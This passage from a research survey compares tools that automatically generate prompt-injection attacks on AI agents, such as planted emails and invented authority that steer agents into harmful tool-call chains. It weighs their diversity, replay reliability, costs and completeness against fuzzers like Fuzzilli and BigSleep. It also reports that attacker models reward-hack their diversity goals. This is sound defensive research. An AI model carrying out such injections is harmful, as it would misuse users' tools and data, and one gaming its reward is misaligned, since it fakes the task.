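The researchers partly blame attack tools' tendency to reuse a trick that works. Both tools reward variety to prevent this, but they measure variety by wording. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), which introduced RL-Hammer, warns that attacker models tend to "reward-hack" such goals. Zorz's examples are changes to capital letters and added text unrelated to the attack. By the researchers' measure, both collections added little new coverage after the early part of training.

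The experiment is small, so a gap of eight tasks out of 40 could be chance. The larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups, but if each result were a coin toss, it would do worse in at least three about 31% of the time. The collections also came from different tools, so they differed in more than size and repetition. PISmith collected about 19 attacks for each practice task it broke and RL-Hammer about 23, so by that crude measure RL-Hammer's smaller collection looks more repetitive. A cleaner test would retrain the model on collections of different sizes from the same tool.

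These figures also do not show that retraining made the model worse than the original. Both copies had been retrained, and the researchers chose the 40 test tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the original model.

An earlier paper from the same three universities has more direct evidence of harm. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that more generated attacks don't necessarily broaden the training data's coverage. Damianakis and Psounis cite the paper's finding that an unseen family of attacks rose in success rate from 25.7% to 30.7% after the researchers added generated attacks clustered around two templates to a model's training.

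He et al. address this by rewarding the attacker for strategies that its earlier attacks don't explain. PIPETTE similarly gives a bonus for a working attack that uses a new technique. Both report that attackers who kept revising their attempts succeeded on no more than about 10% of the test tasks. Both also train the model to check whether its next action serves the user's request, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from more varied attacks.

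### When two attacks count as the same

The simplest way to count distinct attacks is to compare their text. Jain and colleagues count exact duplicates once and report that three attacker models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, using three times as many battles. The combined totals against the three defenders were 25, 30 and 53, which are also the numbers of battles won, so there were no exact duplicates to remove. The result shows that three attackers together won more battles than the best one alone, but not that they found different weaknesses.

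Lambda grouped attacks from the contest by their style of persuasion, such as inventing a prior approval. The post covers 1,433 winning attacks, fewer than the 3,439 in the paper, and doesn't explain the difference. The attacks fell into ten clusters. Four contained 46% of the attacks and worked across 14 of the 21 scenarios, while each of the other six was concentrated in a single scenario. One scenario, about sorting email, had winning attacks from three clusters, so even a thousand more attempts in one style would leave the other two untested there.

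AutoPI, a system by Damianakis and Psounis, tries every technique on a fixed list of 34 for writing an injection, including finer variants of each, and then revises the attempts that failed. They compared it with three other attackers on AgentDojo, using Qwen3.6-35B as the agent's model. The strongest of the three, Climbing the Hill, broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI but used 21 of the techniques, compared with AutoPI's 31. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included an appeal to authority.

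AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because the same list guides its search and measures the result. More successes also tend to include more techniques, so Damianakis and Psounis repeated the count with 98 successes per attacker. AutoPI then averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. They also tried a measure based on text similarity, which doesn't use the list. Across all scenarios, PIMiner matched AutoPI on one version of that measure and beat it on the other.

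They cite a result from another system, ASPIRE, that shows the same conflict between success and variety. A search that kept exploiting what had worked succeeded in 45.5% of tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that kept exploring succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. Each vulnerability is a distinct combination of a consequence, a method and an environment.

The text-based groupings don't depend on which tools the agent called. If one planted email makes an agent forward a contract and another in the same style makes it delete a calendar, Lambda's clusters and AutoPI's list could group them together, while the Kaggle signature would separate them. The opposite happens when two very different emails lead to the same calls, so a collection can be repetitive by one rule and varied by the other.

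Grouping attacks by the fix that stops them, as Klees and colleagues did for crashes, would be more useful to a developer. One Security Arena experiment comes close to this. Jain and colleagues added an instruction for defenders to trust the original material over later additions that contradicted it. In two scenarios where attackers had invented an authority, the attackers' wins fell from 23 in 90 battles to none. In a scenario about a stored secret, attackers won 18 of 45 battles both with and without the instruction. The attacks in the first two scenarios seem to share a weakness that those in the third don't.

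### Minimisation

No published study of agent security appears to minimise a corpus of attacks or a failing trace. The Kaggle entrant shortened messages, but only to fit more attacks into the time limit. The successful injections from AutoPI's sweep have a median length of 31 words, compared with 219 for Climbing the Hill, which suggests that many attacks are longer than they need to be. But the short injections are different attacks, so they don't show which words in the longer ones matter.

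Minimising an attack corpus requires deciding what to preserve. Among the attackers that Damianakis and Psounis compared with AutoPI, the largest collection had 788 successful attacks, and no attacker used more than 22 techniques. A corpus of at most 22 attacks could therefore preserve every technique in any one of their collections, but it might lose most of the tool chains, because the list of techniques doesn't record them.

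Delta debugging is the standard method of minimising a single failing test by removing chunks. *SkillReducer* (2026) applies it to the clauses of the descriptions that tell an agent when to use a skill. The method assumes that the test is monotone, meaning that adding clauses to a working set won't stop it from working.

Attacks on agents can break this assumption. The Kaggle entry with eight actions per attack scored zero, although shorter attacks with only one of those kinds of action worked hundreds of times. If a minimiser tested a medium-length version and restored the missing parts when it failed, it might never reach a shorter version that works.

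Removing a step from an agent's trace is also harder than removing a block from an image file, because deleting a user message or part of a planted document may change several later calls at once.

Two debugging systems deal with this by changing a step and running the rest of the task again. *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for the smallest repair that leads to a correct result in failed runs from mathematics, programming, web research and medical browsing. *DoVer* (2025) makes a minimal change to a failed run by a group of agents and measures whether the agents get further. Both try to fix ordinary failures, whereas minimising an attack would mean finding the fewest steps that still produce the harm.

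Randomness makes either kind of result hard to interpret. Jain and colleagues replayed each of 62 winning input sequences three times, unchanged, on the model it had originally worked against. The attacks succeeded in 67% of the replays, with rates from 44% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 74% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a tester had removed one message before a replay and the attack had failed, the removal might not have caused the failure.

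Suppose an attack works two-thirds of the time and contains ten sentences that have no effect. A minimiser that tests each sentence by removing it and running the attack once will wrongly keep about three of the ten on average, and has less than a 2% chance of removing them all. If it instead allows three runs per sentence and removes the sentence if any run succeeds, the chance of wrongly keeping each one falls to about 4%.

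The extra runs create the opposite problem by making the minimiser more likely to discard sentences that matter. If a sentence raises the success rate from 20% to 67%, the attack still has a 49% chance of working at least once in three runs without it, so the minimiser will discard that sentence about half the time. Smaller effects take far more runs to detect. A tester would need about 130 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 67% to 50%. At ten seconds per run, that is about 22 minutes for each sentence tested, or 11 hours for an attack with 30 sentences.

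In Lambda, about 9% of the winning attacks had a nearly identical twin that failed, sometimes with only one word changed, and Lambda attributes the failure to the changed word. But an attack that works two-thirds of the time will give different results 44% of the time when run twice. Lambda reports no repeat runs of these pairs, so some of the changed words may have made no difference.

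## Comparisons of cost and completeness

A tester choosing between a fuzzer and an attacker model would want to know what each result costs and how much each method misses. The clearest comparison comes from ordinary software, where Google has run both on the same program.

### Fuzzilli and BigSleep

V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Google searches it for bugs with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer made for JavaScript engines, and with BigSleep, which uses a language model to read the code. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares the bugs the two reported between April and September 2026. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually starts on new code within hours. BigSleep runs once a day, reviews the latest changes and writes a test case for each bug it finds. Both send their reports through ClusterFuzz to the same bug tracker.

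The winner depends on what Groß counted:

| Reports counted | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports marked as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities that led to a fix | 37 | 45 |

BigSleep's early reports included many configuration problems with little effect on security, which inflated its total in the first row. The second row favours Fuzzilli partly because it includes duplicates. For example, ClusterFuzz filed one Fuzzilli crash on May 11 and closed it the same day without any developer looking at it, probably because the fix for another report had removed the same bug. Groß calls the last row roughly a tie, and a gap of eight could easily be due to chance.

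In the bug tracker, the vulnerabilities found by the two tools overlapped by 25%. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate overlap. One likely reason is that once developers fix a bug that one tool has reported, the other can no longer find it. Project Zero, the Google security team that did the comparison, therefore also tested how many vulnerabilities reported since 2023 both tools could have found, and estimated an overlap of roughly 60%. That figure could be too high if the training data for BigSleep's model included information about some of the older bugs. By either estimate, each tool finds many vulnerabilities that the other misses, and Groß recommends using both.

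Big Sleep has improved considerably in two years. In October 2024, Project Zero (2024) announced that Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory flaw in the database SQLite. According to SC Media, 150 CPU hours of fuzzing failed to find the same flaw, most likely because of how the fuzzer was configured. But in a passage from *From Naptime to Big Sleep* quoted by Hasnain, the team said it thought at the time that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective.

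Groß gives no cost per bug. Google has put some work into making ClusterFuzz efficient, but not BigSleep, and has tuned neither to minimize that cost.

### What V8 has that agents lack

Groß could count fixed vulnerabilities because V8's developers fix bugs one at a time and record which report each change addresses. An agent's developers may instead retrain the model, which can stop many attacks at once and leave no such record.

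ClusterFuzz also relies on crashes. It groups them by where in the code they happened. This missed the duplicate in May, but it at least gives both tools a common test. Harmful tool calls, however, often return normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with logic bugs, in which a program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best.

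V8 is also far more repeatable than an agent. When a test case stops crashing V8, ClusterFuzz can reasonably treat the bug as fixed. If an attack on an agent works two-thirds of the time, the same rule would wrongly close the report after one replay in three. Dullien's *An age of experimentation* (2026) makes the general point that software engineers are used to testing something once to see whether its behavior has changed, and that one test is not enough with language models.

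The tie on V8 is weak evidence that the two approaches would also tie on agents. Fuzzilli is a mature tool built specifically for JavaScript engines, and V8 can run Fuzzilli's test cases without calling a language model. Agent fuzzers are new and have to wait for the agent's model before every tool call.

### FuzzingBrain V2

*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined the approaches in one system for conventional programs, mainly in C and C++. A language-model agent reads the code and describes places that look vulnerable. A second agent discards those it is sure are harmless, and a third writes inputs meant to crash the program at the remaining places. Meanwhile, one fuzzer explores the program broadly, starting from seeds written by a model, and another mutates the third agent's failed inputs. A vulnerability counts only if an input crashes the program or trips a sanitizer.

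Sheng and colleagues tested it on 40 known vulnerabilities from the final of a 2025 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. It found 36. They also removed parts of the system:

| Version | Found, of 40 | Hard cases found, of 12 | Average minutes per find, recent changes / whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 36 | 9 | 12 / 18 |
| No broad fuzzer | 35 | 8 | 24 / 31 |
| No focused fuzzer | 19 | 0 | 2 / 2 |
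| No tools for analysing a running program | 28 | 1 | 25 / 27 |

The broad fuzzer added only one vulnerability, which could be due to chance, but it roughly halved the time per vulnerability found. The focused fuzzer seems to matter much more, although removing it probably affects more than mutation, because it also runs the inputs that the model writes. The loss of hard cases without the analysis tools is easier to interpret, since the model then had no way to check how far its inputs had got.

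On V8, each approach found many vulnerabilities that the other missed, whereas here the model-guided part found nearly everything on its own. The two results don't conflict, because this test covered only a fixed list of 40, so it couldn't measure what the broad fuzzer might have found elsewhere in the same programs.

The general-purpose coding agent Claude Code found 26 of the 40, with up to two hours of human guidance per case. The contest's winning team had found 29. The comparison with the contest results favors FuzzingBrain V2, because Sheng and colleagues gave it the right fuzzer and sanitizer for each case, while the contestants had to run every combination.

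The 40 cases cost $1,785.60 and used 526 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), or about $50 and 14.6 million tokens per vulnerability found. The costs that Sheng and colleagues list show that about $945, more than half of the total, was spent on the four vulnerabilities the system never found. The other 36 cost about $23 each. Reporting only the cost of successful searches therefore understates the cost per vulnerability found by about half.

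Sheng and colleagues also ran the system on real projects with a budget of about $200 each. Their results list 41 new vulnerabilities in 19 projects, and maintainers have confirmed 26 of them. The abstract instead gives 29 vulnerabilities in 12 projects, all confirmed. If each of the 19 projects used its whole budget, a confirmed vulnerability cost about $146. The figure would be higher if the system also ran on projects where it found nothing.

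One of the hard cases that FuzzingBrain V2 missed needed several coordinated inputs. The system assumes that a single input triggers each vulnerability, so it can't represent an attack in which one request corrupts the program's state and a later request causes the crash. An exploit chain that plants a file in one session and runs it in another has the same structure.

### Reported costs of testing agents

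ChainFuzzer has the most detailed figures on resource use of any agent fuzzer discussed so far. Wu and colleagues report that testing 20 applications took 120.8 million tokens, 236,000 tool calls and 68 hours on one computer. That is about 331,000 tokens, 650 tool calls and 11 minutes for each of the 365 vulnerabilities. The first vulnerability in an application took 19 minutes to find on average.

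Much of the effort went into getting the agents to follow the chains. A prompt had to work five times in a row to pass, and 2,213 did. Chains averaged 4.7 calls in the sample that Wu and colleagues checked by hand, so the passing runs alone used about 52,000 tool calls, more than a fifth of the total.

The count of 120.8 million tokens may cover only ChainFuzzer's own model and leave out the agents it tested, which could account for a large part of the cost. The count averages only 512 tokens per tool call. An agent's model normally reads the descriptions of its tools before each call, and these applications have 50 tools on average, so the descriptions alone should take far more than 512 tokens.

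The other systems report less. Dashes mark missing figures:

| System | Access needed | Tokens or queries | Time | Results | Cost per result | How confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainFuzzer | Source code and traces | 120.8 million tokens, 236,000 tool calls | 68 hours | 365 vulnerabilities | 331,000 tokens | Automatic checks at the sink |
| AgentFuzz | Source code and traces | – | At most 69 hours | 34 flaws | At most 2 hours | Automatic checks, then by hand |
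| ToFu | Tools it can run, ideally in Python | About 3,000 model calls | 25 hours, plus 816 hours of long runs | 253 bugs | About 12 model calls | Sanitizers, then by hand |
| AgentVigil | Success or failure of each attack | 30 or 100 new templates | – | 71% or 70% of benchmark tasks broken | – | The benchmarks' own checks |
| T-MAP | Traces | 300 prompts per server | – | About 37 successful prompts per server | About 8 prompts | Model judge |
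| SIRAJ | Tool descriptions and traces | Up to 3 rewrites per refused test | – | 51% of refused tests succeeded | At most 6 rewrites | Model judge |

Several of these figures are calculations from published numbers. AgentFuzz searches for at most five minutes per sink, and the 20 agents it tested contained 828 calls to functions on its sink list, so its searches would have taken at most 69 hours if run one after another. For each tool, ToFu calls its model twice and fuzzes for one minute, and it executed about 1,500 tools in a full run.

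### Why the rows can't be ranked

The systems attacked different targets. ToFu sends hostile arguments straight to a tool, so it doesn't have to persuade an agent. ChainFuzzer has to get a whole agent to follow a chain, which is much harder. SIRAJ's agents are simulations, and AgentVigil's tasks come from benchmarks that specify the attacker's goal in advance.

The attackers also differ. The attacker is the user in T-MAP, an outsider who plants text in AgentVigil, and either one in ChainFuzzer. ChainFuzzer's token use per vulnerability therefore depends on which attacks are counted. A developer whose users run the agent on their own laptops may care only about the 140 cases with planted content. Dividing the full token count by 140 gives 863,000 tokens per vulnerability instead of 331,000. Another developer might count each vulnerable sink tool once, because one repair could fix several chains.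 ChainFuzzer found 199 sink tools, which gives at least 607,000 tokens per tool.

A "result" may be anything from a flaw in the code to a single successful prompt. Ananto and colleagues merged ToFu's duplicate reports, so a bug that affects five tools counts once. T-MAP's 37 successful prompts may all exploit the same weakness in the agent's model. Severity also varies, and two-thirds of ToFu's bugs belong to fairly mild types.

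The table also leaves out people's time. Ananto and colleagues checked 508 reports by hand, reproducing the bugs and reading the code to work out what each server was meant to do. At ten minutes per report, this would have taken 85 hours, more than three times as long as all the one-minute runs combined. A method with a fast search and many false alarms can easily take more time overall than one with a slow search and a strict oracle.

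Costs also change quickly. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes using language models to find compiler bugs. The day after it was published, Anthropic released a new model and a new mode for its coding agent. In preliminary tests, these cut the cost of finding each moderately or very serious bug to perhaps a fifth, with what Lebar calls "very large error bars". ChainFuzzer used GPT-4o and ToFu used GPT-4.1, both old models by late 2026, so their costs may no longer be a good guide.

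### Tests on the same targets

None of the studies discussed here compares a fuzzer with a model-driven attacker on the same agents, with the same budget and oracle. T-MAP gave each of its search methods the same number of prompts, but every method used a language model to write the attacks.

Ananto and colleagues' comparison of ToFu with five other systems came closest to being like-for-like, but the systems looked for different kinds of problems and had very different budgets. ToFu had 60 seconds per tool, ToolFuzz had ten iterations, VIPER-MCP had ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed each tool once.

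The recorded model use shows how differently the systems spend money. VIPER-MCP made 39,982 model calls and ToolFuzz made 21,614, compared with roughly 3,000 for ToFu. Cisco's scanner made only 4,915 calls, but those calls used 35.9 million input tokens. VIPER-MCP made about 3,600 calls for each of its 11 confirmed attacks, while ToFu made about 12 for each bug.

This 300-fold gap exists mostly because only VIPER-MCP tests whether an agent can be led to carry out the attack. A developer deciding which tools to repair may not need this more expensive test, but someone trying to find out whether an outsider can attack a particular agent does need it, and ToFu can't provide it.

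### Three claims of completeness

When a search stops finding new exploit chains, a tester might claim that every listed chain has been tested, that new finds have become rare, or that no harmful chain exists. These claims need very different evidence.

Directed search is best suited to measuring how many candidate chains have been tested, because it starts by listing them. ChainFuzzer listed 2,388 chains and produced reliable prompts for 2,213, so it tried 93% of its list. The other 175 may include working attacks that the system couldn't get the agent to perform. Even for the chains it tried, a few failed attempts don't rule out an attack with a low success rate. The 93% figure also doesn't account for chains missing from the list.

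ToFu supports a similar claim about single tools, but the claim is weaker because ToFu executed fewer than half of its servers' tools in a full run.

Model-driven red teaming can also work through a list if the designer supplies one, such as T-MAP's 64 cells or AgentVigil's benchmark tasks. But these are lists of goals and styles, and each entry covers an unlimited number of possible chains. SIRAJ uses a model to write the list of outcomes, so the list's completeness depends on which outcomes that model generates.

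### When new finds become rare

Any search can provide evidence for the second claim if it records what it finds and when. Fuzzers have an advantage because they make many runs under a fixed procedure, which Good–Turing and similar estimates require.

In ToFu, new bugs became rarer as the runs got longer. Its one-minute runs took about 25 hours in total and found 231 bugs, or one every six or seven minutes. The 24-hour runs on 34 servers found only 22 more, or one every 37 hours of total run time.

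Any two of ToFu's repeated one-minute runs shared only 75% to 81% of the distinct bugs they found between them. This range is a useful baseline for judging overlap between different methods, because even repeating the same search would give an overlap well below 100%.

The V8 figures show how much a completeness estimate can depend on measuring overlap correctly. If the percentages are shares of all the distinct vulnerabilities found, an overlap of 25% means that the two tools found about 66 vulnerabilities between them, 16 of them in common. Capture–recapture then estimates a total of about 100, which leaves 35 unfound. With an overlap of 60%, the same calculation leaves only about three. Neither estimate is reliable, because both tools probably tend to find the easy bugs, which would make the estimates too low.

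A search can also stop finding new flaws because of its setup. Google (2024) used AI to write new fuzz targets, the small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to the code being tested. One found a vulnerability that had probably been present for two decades and that the existing human-written targets could not have reached. Another found a new flaw in a cJSON library function that already had its own fuzz target. Google notes that the same lines of code can behave differently under different settings.

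The evidence that finds have become rare is weaker for attacker models, partly because different models find such different things. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a study in which the company Echo used Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 to search three open-source projects. The models had the same instructions, code and validation process. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 were found by two models, and 100 were found by only one.

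With so little overlap, a tester who used one model until it found nothing new would probably still have missed most of the issues. A version of Chao's formula for three lists suggests that all three models missed at least another 170. This estimate could be far too high, because the 121 are only potential issues, and each false alarm is likely to come from only one model. Chance may also explain some of the disagreement, as in ToFu's repeated runs.

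The second claim therefore applies only to a particular search. Fuzzing can support it for the seeds, sanitizers and settings used, and testing with an attacker model can support it for one model version and set of instructions, if someone records enough runs. A different model may find more exploit chains, and the developer cannot know which model an attacker will use.

### Proving that no harmful chain exists

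Neither approach can support the third claim, because that would require a search that covers every request, every piece of outside text and every chain length, and an oracle that recognises every kind of harm.

A developer can make narrower claims of this kind by limiting what the tools can do. Wu and colleagues recommend replacing a tool that runs any command with one that fills checked values into a fixed command. They also suggest allowing network requests only to approved addresses, and blocking a dangerous call whenever its argument comes from an untrusted source. If a tool can send requests only to three approved addresses, no chain can use it to send data to a fourth, whatever the model outputs and even if nobody has listed that chain.

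A check against rules doesn't cover harm that the rules allow, such as sending the wrong customer's data to an approved address. The check must also be correct, and programmers make mistakes in safety code too. FuzzingBrain V2 found a memory flaw in a widely used text-processing library, in a function whose name included the word "safe". The function wrote its output before checking whether there was room for it. The existing fuzz target had missed the flaw because it tested only the standard version of the function, which always sets aside enough space.
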